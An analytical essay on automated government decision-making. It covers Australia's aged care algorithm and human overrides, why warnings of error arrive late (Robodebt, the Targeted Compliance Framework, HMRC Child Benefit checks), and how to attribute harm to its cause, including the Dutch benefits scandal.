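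The charity MND Australia made a similar point in April, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The charity's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself. MND, or motor neurone disease, progressively paralyses people, sometimes very quickly. On 4 June the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a special priority pathway for people who have it.

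The pathway corrects the rules rather than individual decisions, so it can help patients who would never have asked for a review. But because it depends on diagnosis, someone with a different illness that progresses just as quickly is still subject to the ordinary priority rule.

### The Ombudsman's report and the replies to it

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on 26 October 2026 that concluded the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that this was one of ten recommendations and quotes Anderson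 as saying that the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created.

The investigation heard from families, including one whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. It did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or how often people got a wrong result. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the report, rightly cautions that such a case is not a statistical evaluation. The report therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when a result is wrong, the person best placed to see the error cannot replace the result.

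Anderson also found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Complaints about individual cases can lead the department to correct the rule that caused them. Outsiders have struggled to look for such faults. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, which Anderson welcomed, but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

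In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. More data from the same questionnaires would not settle the matter. According to the Hindustan Times article, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and there is no public evidence that anyone checked whether people at each level then received enough care to do well.

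The department "noted" the recommendation to allow overrides and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A procedure announced in July lets assessors refer results to the department if they believe them to be wrong, but Anderson doubted that this was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of the Guardian's report. In October the government promised a further review route for exceptional circumstances and said it expects to open it in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due to be published in the first half of 2027.

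In July 2026, the Inspector-General of Aged Care told senators in the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* that flaws in the tool were among several features of the programme that too often hasten older people's decline. In November 2026, according to Head Topics, the Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change to the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms at the point of assessment. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027, and senators from the governing Labor Party reserved their position until then.

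Under the committee's timing, an override at the point of assessment prevents a wrong decision from taking effect for the person waiting for care. The government's new route starts after the person has received the decision. Neither automatically helps people whom the algorithm has already misclassified. A bill that the opposition introduced in June would partly address this by giving anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment on request.

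### The case for consistency

The department had a serious reason for removing the override. Greg Pugh, a senior official there, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at level four, then the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in need may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Funding is limited, so a generous assessor in one region can leave less for people elsewhere.

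Consistency is a different goal from accuracy, however. Suppose four people have identical needs and should all get level 5. Four assessors might put them at levels 4, 5, 5 and 6, getting two wrong. An algorithm that puts them all at level 4 is consistent but underfunds all four. If it put them all at level 5, it would be more consistent and more accurate than the assessors. Nobody has published measurements that show which case is closer to what the Australian algorithm does.

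Critics also dispute that the results are consistent. HelloCare (2026) reported in January that similar clients were getting different classifications. This could happen even if the algorithm always gives the same result for the same answers, because two assessors may record the same person's abilities differently, or a small difference in the answers may move someone to a different level.

Forbidding overrides may even encourage such differences. An assessor who knows that truthful answers will produce too little help has a reason to describe the person as slightly frailer than they are. Polish job-centre clerks adjusted answers in this way when they disagreed with their profiling software. It is not known how many Australian assessors do the same, but if some do, the result again depends on the assessor, and no record shows it. An open override at least leaves a record that the department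 can compare between regions.

### Comparing three ways to allow an override

An agency that wants to restore human judgement without bringing back the old inconsistency can let each assessor override results freely, require a colleague's signature on each override, or have assessors refer disputed results to a central team. Overrides can also add errors, so the choice depends on how well each option separates good objections from bad ones.

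Suppose the algorithm makes 10,000 classifications and gets 800 wrong. Assessors object to 60 per cent of the wrong results and 5 per cent of the right ones, making 480 justified objections and 460 unjustified ones. A colleague approves 80 per cent of the justified objections and 40 per cent of the unjustified ones, while a specialist central team approves 90 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. An objection takes 10 minutes to write up, a colleague's check adds 20 minutes, and a central referral takes two hours of staff time in all. These figures are invented, and the example assumes every justified override leads to the right level.

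| Design | Wrong results corrected | Right results overturned | Errors that remain | Extra staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Free override | 480 | 460 | 780 | 157 |
| Second signature | 384 | 184 | 600 | 470 |
| Central team, half of objections referred | 216 | 23 | 607 | 940 |
| Central team, all objections referred | 432 | 46 | 414 | 1,880 |

Free override takes little time or money, but in this example it barely reduces the number of errors. It is also the option most likely to make decisions inconsistent, because one assessor may object to 2 per cent of results and another to 20 per cent. It depends heavily on the assessors' skill, and Anderson found that the department had not checked whether all of them had the required clinical qualifications.

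Requiring a second signature prevents many bad overrides and adds a modest amount of work. It does less for consistency if both people work in the same office, since they may share the habits that produced the regional gaps. Pairing assessors with colleagues in other regions would reduce this problem. Anderson's proposal resembles a second signature when the delegate did not do the interview, because the assessor could object and the delegate would decide.

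The central team applies one standard to the whole country and leaves the fewest errors if assessors refer their objections. If the form is long or the answer takes weeks, assessors may refer only half of them, and the team then leaves no fewer errors than requiring a colleague's signature would, at twice the cost. Narrow rules on which objections qualify have the same effect. Under the government's planned route for exceptional circumstances, an ordinary one-level mistake might not qualify, even though it could cost someone 5,300 dollars a year.

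The expense of a central team is easy to overestimate. In this example, with 200,000 assessments a year, handling every objection would take the team 37,600 hours a year, or about 22 full-time staff. By comparison, the Australian National Audit Office puts the five-year contracts for carrying out the assessments at 1.5 billion dollars. Delay is probably a more serious problem than expense, especially for someone whose illness is progressing quickly. To avoid it, the assessor's level could apply at once and the central team could confirm or reverse it later, though the department would then have to decide whether to recover any overpayment.

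A central team also makes it easier to correct the algorithm's rules. If assessors across the country object to the results for people with both dementia and a high risk of falling, the team will see those files together. If assessors can instead override results freely or with a local signature, the same objections remain in dozens of separate offices unless someone at the department collects them and has the authority to change the algorithm.

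## Why warnings arrive late or not at all

An agency can correct a faulty rule only after someone with the authority to change it learns about the fault. The detection delay runs from the first wrong decision until that moment, and the correction delay runs from then until the agency corrects the rule. Both can last for years, even when the people who receive the decisions know immediately that something is wrong.

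### Complaints, appeals, audits and outcomes

Agencies learn of mistakes in a few ordinary ways. The delays in this table are rough and vary between programmes.

| How the agency finds out | Usual delay after the decision | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Weeks | People who do not notice the error, cannot get through or gained from it |
| Appeals | Months, sometimes over a year | People who miss the deadline, lack evidence or give up and pay |
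| Audits | A year or more | People outside the sample, and people whose files look correct |
| Outcomes, such as a new crime | Months to years | People for whom the decision prevented the outcome |

Complaints are usually the fastest warning. They alerted HMRC to problems with its Child Benefit checks about two months into the rollout. But complaints come almost entirely from people who lost money. If the payroll file had understated Carol Dunn's earnings, she would have received too much rent supplement and had no reason to complain. She may not report the real error either, if she assumes a figure from the tax office must be right.

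An appeal takes longer but produces a reasoned judgement from someone outside the original decision. To appeal, a person has to know that they can and what they are appealing against. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) described the information that Australian agencies gave to job seekers who had lost payments as vague and incoherent, and found that letters did not sufficiently explain the penalties.

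Audits can reach people who never complain if the auditors choose cases at random. The auditors also have to check sources outside the file, because Dunn's payment matches the income recorded in it.

### Why the share of successful appeals is not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed depends as much on who appeals as on how many decisions are wrong, yet managers often cite it as a measure of how well a system works.

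| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 3,000 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 100 | 30 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 95 | 140 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Actual error rate | 5 per cent | 30 per cent |

Agency B makes six times as many mistakes as agency A but looks much better because so few people with a good case appeal. Only 1 per cent of them do, compared with 20 per cent at agency A, perhaps because a charity helps people there. Agency B's rate could be this low if its software's mistakes mostly affect people who are seriously ill or read poorly, since the same difficulties would keep them from appealing.

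Successful appeals set a minimum for the share of refusals that were wrong. Because 100 appeals against Agency A succeeded, at least 1 per cent of its refusals were wrong. This minimum can be too low if an agency concedes its weakest cases before a hearing, because the tribunal never rules on them.

The reasons for the rulings are more useful than the percentage. If a tribunal finds that the agency had no legal power to use a calculation, that finding is relevant to everyone whose payment depends on it, even if few of them appealed.

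### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Some errors never appear in the data because the decision prevents the event that would reveal them. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial and detains 300. If 105 of those released fail to return to court, officials can count them, but they can't count how many of those detained would have returned. The number of needless detentions could be anything from 0 to 300.

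This is the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome from which a model learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. The bias makes stricter decisions look more accurate. If the judge detains another 100 people, fewer defendants will probably miss court, and the court's statistics will show an improvement even if 90 of the 100 would have turned up.

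A statistician might try to fill the gap by looking at released defendants who resemble the detained ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions this requires. Among people with the same recorded facts, release must have been unrelated to how they would behave, and people of every kind must have had some chance of release. The first condition fails if the judge noticed something unrecorded, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. The records may then give only a range of possible error rates. The second fails if judges detain everyone accused of a certain crime, because no similar defendants were released for comparison.

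De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. For example, if experienced judges would all detain a certain kind of defendant, a model could learn from that agreement. But if the experts share a prejudice, the model will learn it too.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that disagreement between officials can also help reveal mistaken refusals, because a person whom one official turns down might have been accepted by another. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a strict judge and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 miss court. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 300 people account for the extra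 60 failures. The other 240 came back, so the strict judge probably detained about 240 similar people needlessly. Both judges would detain the remaining 100 defendants, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many of them would have come back.

The problem occurs wherever officials screen people in or out, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, for example, some outcomes, such as foster placement, are visible only for families that officials investigate. This limits what the encouraging evidence from Allegheny County can show, because nobody knows what home visits would have found in the families that screeners chose not to investigate.

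Benefit agencies have less excuse for not knowing whether they made a mistake. A payslip would show whether Dunn earned 460 or 520 dollars, whatever the agency decided. The outcome is unobservable only when the right answer depends on what would have happened later, such as whether an older person with more home care would have stayed out of a nursing home.

### What each week of delay costs

If a fault produces wrong decisions at a steady rate, the total is:

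wrong decisions = wrong decisions per week × (detection delay + correction delay)

If an agency makes 100 wrong decisions a week, takes 30 weeks to recognise the fault and another 10 to stop it, it will make 4,000 wrong decisions. Saving a week at either stage prevents 100 of them.

Hardship grows faster than this when people go without money until the agency repairs the fault for everyone. In the example, those affected in the first week wait 40 weeks and those affected in the last week hardly wait at all. The average wait is 20 weeks, so the 4,000 people affected spend a total of 80,000 weeks without the right payment. If the agency took 20 weeks instead of 40, 2,000 people would wait an average of 10 weeks, which would cut the total by three-quarters to 20,000 weeks.

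Agencies can rarely make tribunals work faster, but they can control how many decisions the software makes before any feedback arrives. If appeals take 30 weeks, software making 20,000 decisions a week will have made 600,000 before the first rulings, while a pilot limited to 50 a week will have made 1,500.

Agencies can also pause a doubtful process before they have found the cause of the problem. Some people will go on receiving money they are not entitled to during the pause, but it can be short, and the agency may be able to recover the money later, whereas a tenant evicted over missed rent cannot easily get the flat back. HMRC took about two weeks to pause its Child Benefit enquiries, which was quick for government, but it opened thousands of new enquiries in that time.

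### Steering with old information

Delay also makes it harder to choose the right correction. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) had people run a simulated beer supply chain where orders took time to arrive. They had to keep enough beer in stock without paying to store too much. Their orders swung far above and below what they needed, mainly because they failed to allow for beer they had ordered but not yet received. Most participants blamed outside events for the swings, although their own orders had caused them.

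A benefits manager could easily do the same. Suppose an agency gets 300 complaints a week about wrongful suspensions and wants no more than 100. Each five-point increase in the fraud model's threshold would cut weekly complaints by 100, but people complain eight weeks after a suspension. The manager raises the threshold by five points, sees no change after four weeks and raises it by another five. Those two increases are enough to meet the target, but at week eight the latest figure is still 300, so the manager adds five more. Complaints then start to fall because of the first increase, but the manager naturally credits the third. By week 16 complaints reach zero, the software is missing fraud that it used to catch, and the manager starts to lower the threshold again.

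The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found similar difficulties when he put people in charge of fighting simulated forest fires. They lost more forest when reports from the fire crews reached them late, and they did little to adapt to the delay. They could, for instance, have let crews on the spot make more of the decisions.

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), however, did not find that longer delays worsened performance. Participants did worse when their own actions had a stronger effect on the conditions they faced. Participants in all these experiments were playing unfamiliar games, whereas an agency can write down when each change should show up in its figures and wait until then before making another. The experiments are therefore most relevant to managers who want to fix a problem but misread late information. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast,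 lasted because officials did not act on early warnings.

### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefits that people had supposedly received by under-reporting their wages. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview. The law based a person's benefit on their actual income each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year, so the software averaged them, much as Michigan's unemployment agency had averaged quarterly wages.

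As a simplified example, a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200 dollars. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, a total of 26,000 dollars. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. She receives 7,800 dollars and is entitled to all of it.

The software handles her case as follows:

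1. It divides 26,000 dollars by 26 fortnights, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight.
2. It compares this with the zero she reported and treats the difference as undeclared income.
3. It recalculates her benefit. An income of 1,000 dollars is 800 above the limit, so it cuts the benefit by 400 dollars, to 200.
4. It multiplies the 400 dollars by the 13 fortnights of her claim and records a debt of 5,200 dollars.
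5. If it adds the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, she owes 5,720 dollars.

Her true debt is zero. If she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and hidden it, her yearly income would also have been 26,000 dollars, but the debt of 5,200 dollars would have been correct. Her employment dates would show which case applies, but her yearly income would not.

The government used to check such dates. Each year, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest and most suspicious differences. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from only three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace. The department planned to handle most cases entirely online, without an officer, and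 the expected savings depended on this.

Claimants now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, and the software averaged the income of anyone who did not respond. Some people responded and confirmed the yearly figure, which was correct, without knowing that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging.

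In September 2016, after a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week without having properly evaluated the pilots. It was now contacting as many people in a week as its officers used to review in a year.

### Five years of warnings

The royal commission's overview describes a long series of warnings about averaging.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
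| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set policy, doubt that averaging fits the law | The proposal goes to cabinet without mentioning averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts, and a national welfare body writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors write in a draft that the law does not permit averaging | Officials never have the draft finalised |
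| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors advise that averaging cannot prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | Officials recalculate that person's debt as zero and seek further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone cannot prove a debt | On 19 November the government announces an end to debts based solely on averaging |

The table leaves out the tribunal that heard claimants' appeals, which should have provided the clearest warning. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal refused to accept averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. A minister gave the number of refusals as 424 in the Department of Social Services'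 *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The royal commission found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law.

The Department of Human Services did what the tribunal ordered for each person who won and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong, but an appeal would have gone to a higher level, whose decisions were public, unlike those at the first level. Because it did not appeal, each claimant's win stayed private, and the next claimant had to start again without knowing about it.

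Part of the department's defence was the volume of rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have sorted the rulings by the reason the claimant won, and hundreds would have shared the same reason. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies set up a system to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

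There were also very few rulings against averaging compared with the number of people affected. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, roughly 880 people for every ruling, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and could have stopped the scheme much sooner. The departments gave the office a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said the scheme had since changed to address the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited that report against their critics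 for years. An outside check that relies on the agency's own account can lengthen the delay, because people can use its findings to dismiss later warnings.

How much of the delay came from detecting the problem and how much from correcting it depends on whose knowledge counts. The royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Measured from then, correction took almost three years. If the lawyers' 2014 advice counts as detection, officials had the essential warning before the first letter went out. In either case, better monitoring of the software would have made little difference.

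### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's next failure of this kind was much smaller, and nobody in charge seems to have known about it for the first 17 months. It involved the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software kept applying the old law after parliament changed it.

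In the framework's last stage, a third failure could cost someone four weeks of payments. An official at Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software immediately cancelled the payment. This was lawful until April 2022 because, under the law, the official "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but attended later that day. Neither the software nor the officials' procedure included this step.

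The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, had drafted the amendment believing it would not change existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". The department replied that it expected no changes to the process, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

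Routine checks could not find the fault because they relied on the same mistaken belief about the law. Testers compared the software with the department's business rules, which it followed correctly. Services Australia had a system for spotting decisions without legal support, but its staff thought these were lawful. Job seekers were also unlikely to notice the fault, because the letter correctly stated that they had missed an appointment and few people would know that one word of the statute had changed.

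Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The advice became final in September 2024. In July 2023, the Robodebt royal commission had recommended that two other agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they had not. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but concluded that the March draft gave it enough reason to act.

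The Ombudsman's second report counts 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, a trade report, puts the number of people at 9,642. This is almost certainly a misreading of the first report, where 964 is followed by a superscript 2 marking a footnote.

If the 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 were spread evenly, there would have been about eight a week nationwide. That is too few to produce the large number of calls that alerted HMRC, which may help explain the long detection delay. At the same rate, about 350 of the cancellations would have happened during the correction delay of almost ten months, and more than 100 after the draft advice.

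The damage fell disproportionately on people poorly placed to protest. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading. By December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances properly, but nobody can now know what the official would have decided.

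The framework may also have harmed people other than the 964. The Ombudsman's second report mentions concerns about cancellations under a different provision and cites a Guardian analysis that puts the number of people unlawfully affected at more than 300,000. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), penalties that reduce or cancel payments remained on hold in December 2025. The department planned to have officials consider each person's circumstances before any future penalty.

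The same software had other faults that the department took even longer to fix. In April 2020 its technical staff found an error that kept people in the last penalty stage for too long, and in June 2021 they found another with the same effect. The two errors affected 1,165 people, and the department did not release repairs until August and September 2023. Those repairs caused a new error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people before the department fixed it in April 2024.

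## Tracing harm to its cause when several systems are involved

An agency that knows it has harmed people still has to find out which part of a system, or which change to it, caused the harm. This is called attribution. If 300 more people than usual wrongly lose their rent money in a month, the cause could be a bad payroll file, a stricter fraud threshold, a confusing letter or a short deadline. Each cause needs a different fix. If the agency fixes the wrong thing, people keep losing money while their case officers believe the problem is solved.

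### Two changes that do more harm together

Suppose Carol Dunn's benefits agency posts 10,000 review forms a month and allows four weeks for a reply. Each month, 100 people who are entitled to benefits miss the deadline and lose them. To save money, the agency considers putting the form in claimants' online accounts instead and cutting the reply time to ten days.

| Wrongful suspensions per 10,000 forms | Four weeks to reply | Ten days to reply |
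|---|---|---|
| Form by post | 100 | 160 |
| Form in online account | 150 | 400 |

Sending a form online instead of by post does modest harm alone, as does cutting the reply deadline from four weeks to ten days. Someone who gets a letter can usually answer it within ten days, and someone who checks her online account every two weeks will see the form in time if she has four weeks to reply. But if both changes are made, the deadline can pass before she next logs in.

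Together the changes cause 300 extra wrongful suspensions. Moving the form online causes 50 by itself, and the shorter deadline causes 60. The other 190 come from the interaction, meaning they happen only when both changes are in place. This figure assumes that separate effects add up. If they multiply instead, the two changes would raise suspensions from 100 to 240 without any interaction (100 × 1.5 × 1.6), and the interaction would account for only the remaining 160 of the 400 total.

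Managers may still want to divide all 300 suspensions between the changes, perhaps because two teams have to share the compensation bill. A common rule, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages what each change adds over every order in which the agency could have made them. Moving the form online adds 50 suspensions if it comes first and 240 if it comes after the shorter deadline, an average of 145. The deadline adds 60 or 250, an average of 155. This splits the 190 equally. The rule is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't establish how many suspensions each change caused. Splitting the 190 in proportion to the separate effects would give about 136 and 164 from the same facts.

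The Shapley figures also do not show how many suspensions each repair would prevent. If the agency goes back to posting the form, suspensions fall from 400 to 160, a drop of 240, which is far more than the Shapley figure of 145 for that change. Restoring the four-week deadline instead would prevent 250. Either repair alone removes the whole interaction, so the agency can choose the cheaper one, which is probably the longer deadline.

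This analysis requires all four numbers in the table. An agency that made both changes on the same day would know only that suspensions rose from 100 to 400. The same increase could have occurred if the online form caused all of it, or if the two changes caused harm only in combination. Each additional change doubles the number of combinations, so four changes have 16 and ten have 1,024.

### Harm recorded elsewhere and data overwritten

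The agency that causes a harm may not be the one that records it. A tenant who loses her rent supplement in March may be evicted in September. The benefits agency records a closed case and lower spending, while the city's housing office registers a homeless family with no record of why the rent went unpaid. Connecting the two requires legal permission to link the records, a reliable way to match people, and the date of each event. Even with linked records, a rise in evictions that September might be due to higher rents rather than lost supplements.

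Records can also change before anyone investigates. Suppose Dunn's employer corrects the payroll file in May, and the tax office replaces 520 dollars with 460. An investigator who opens her case in June sees an income of 460 dollars and a supplement of 60. The formula correctly calculated that supplement from the old income figure, but that figure is no longer in the record. Since an income of 460 should produce a supplement of 75, the investigator may conclude that the formula is broken and ask the programmers to repair it.

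Software updates can make harm harder to trace. If an agency updated its fraud model in April and kept no copy of the old one, nobody can recalculate a score from March. To tell a fault in the model from a fault in the data, an investigator would have to know which version scored a claim and with what threshold.

### HMRC's pilot and rollout

HMRC's Child Benefit checks are a real example of several changes happening at once. To compare the pilot with the first rollout, the National Audit Office counted all the matches HMRC investigated, including people a payroll check had cleared. The pilot's 61 per cent ineligible rate excluded those people. These are the results as of April 2026.

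| Share of matches investigated | Pilot (4,183 matches) | First rollout (23,794 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 54 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Confirmed eligible | 34 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 13 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 3 per cent |

At least four changes after the pilot could have pushed the ineligible share in different directions. The five-year search could have lowered it by bringing in more people who had come home long before. The 14-page letter could have raised it by discouraging eligible people from replying, since HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not. Telephone confirmation could have lowered it by making it easier for ineligible people to pass. The simplified payroll check, which HMRC says was less robust than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant, could also have lowered it.

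HMRC initially attributed the fall to the telephone option. The National Audit Office agrees that this option probably lowered the standard of evidence, but it calls the comparison "not straightforward" and does not estimate how much of the 16-percentage-point fall each change caused. It had no sound way to do so, because four changes can be combined in 16 ways and the comparison covers only the two combinations used in the pilot and the rollout.

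The figures rule out some simple explanations. If every unsettled case turned out to be ineligible, the rollout's share would rise only to about 41 per cent. The payroll check cleared about 2,300 more people than it would have at the pilot's rate. Even if all of them were ineligible, the share would be about 48 per cent, still below 54. But it is impossible to tell from these totals how much of the remaining gap comes from old absences and how much from easier telephone confirmation.

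The answer matters because the two explanations call for conflicting repairs. If old absences explain most of the fall, HMRC should search a shorter period. If the telephone option explains most of it, the true share of ineligible claims may hardly have fallen, and HMRC may have let some people keep money they were not entitled to.

HMRC could learn more by comparing groups within the rollout, such as people who got the 14-page letter and people who got the six-page one. But it could not tell the auditors how many claimants had travelled to the European countries concerned, because the data's format made it hard for staff to extract. HMRC again changed many things at once for the second rollout. That was sensible because claimants needed protection quickly, but it will also make any improvement hard to attribute to a particular change.

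### Dutch benefit debts and children taken into care

Suspected harm is even harder to attribute when it occurs in a different part of government from the error. Many Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly pursued over childcare benefits also had children taken into care. NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022) reported 2,090 such children since 2015. This figure cannot show how many would have stayed at home if the tax authority had not pursued their parents.

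*Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* ("Youth protection and the benefits scandal"), a 2022 study by Statistics Netherlands (CBS), examined whether the scandal led to child-protection measures, in which a court places a family under supervision or transfers custody to a guardian. It first compared victims with other households that received childcare benefit. In the year before the tax authority's first wrongful correction, about 3 per cent of the victims' households already had such a measure, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. Victims were more often poor or single parents, so they were more likely to come into contact with child protection in any case.

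CBS therefore built a second comparison group. It matched each victim with a parent from the same year who had the same national origin and number of children, choosing the one with the closest propensity score. This score is the estimated chance of becoming a victim, given characteristics such as income, education and unpaid health insurance. In the three years after the wrongful correction, about 4 per cent of victims' households and about 4 per cent of matched households had a protection measure, compared with 1 per cent of the wider group. CBS found no significant rise among victims and no evidence that the scandal had led to extra measures.

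This was a much better test than counting children, but it has several weaknesses:

- More than 25,000 parents were registered as victims. CBS could use just under 5,000, because only fully reviewed files had a usable date and its data on child protection covered limited years.
- CBS did not know how much each family owed. A debt of 1,500 euros and one of 50,000 counted equally, although the larger one is far more likely to break up a household.
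- The date marks a correction in the tax authority's system. A family might feel the consequences only when the authority collected the money, perhaps years later and outside the three-year window.
- The study covered all protection measures, while the public dispute is about removals from home. A family that went from supervision to removal would not count as a change.

The sample was also too small for CBS to detect small effects reliably. By a rough calculation, chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.8 percentage points between two groups of 5,000 when the rate is 4 per cent. If the scandal had led to measures in an extra 25 of the 5,000 families, or 0.5 points, CBS would probably have missed it. CBS also found no significant effect when it looked separately at single parents, people on low incomes and people with a migration background, but small effects are even harder to detect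 in these smaller groups.

CBS acknowledged that some families might have had a measure because of the scandal, but its headings were less careful. One stated that being a victim "does not raise" the chance of a measure. According to Inspectie JenV (2023), the Dutch justice inspectorate, CBS corrected this in January 2023 to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average. The findings stayed the same, but the correction matters because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none.

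In 2025, a government commission led by Mariëtte Hamer concluded instead that the scandal had played a central role in removals, and put the number of children removed at 3,532 or more, according to NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations*. The commission relied on case files and conversations with parents and children. Unlike CBS's data, this evidence can show how a debt led to stress, a separation and then a removal, but it is weaker for judging whether a child would have been removed without the debt.

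The annexes to the commission's report, *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice", Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), show where one of the counts came from. The justice ministry linked the tax authority's list of victims with records from the courts and the child protection board, and found 3,103 children who appeared in both. This establishes an overlap, but some overlap would exist even if the debts had caused no removals.

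The commission had also asked CBS for data on the families. CBS refused in January 2025 because it could not build a proper comparison group. It did not have reliable dates for when each family's trouble began, or a complete record of removals among families outside the scandal. The lack of reliable dates also weakens CBS's 2022 study. If a family's trouble began before the recorded date, CBS would have matched it with a family in similar trouble for other reasons, which would hide part of the effect.

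The two conclusions can both be true. Debt may have led to removal mainly in families that were already struggling, where neither the debt nor the earlier problems would have been enough alone. The commission would find such families by talking to them, while CBS, working with averages, could miss them. The evidence supports the claim that the scandal contributed to some of the 3,532 removals, but does not support attributing all of them to it.

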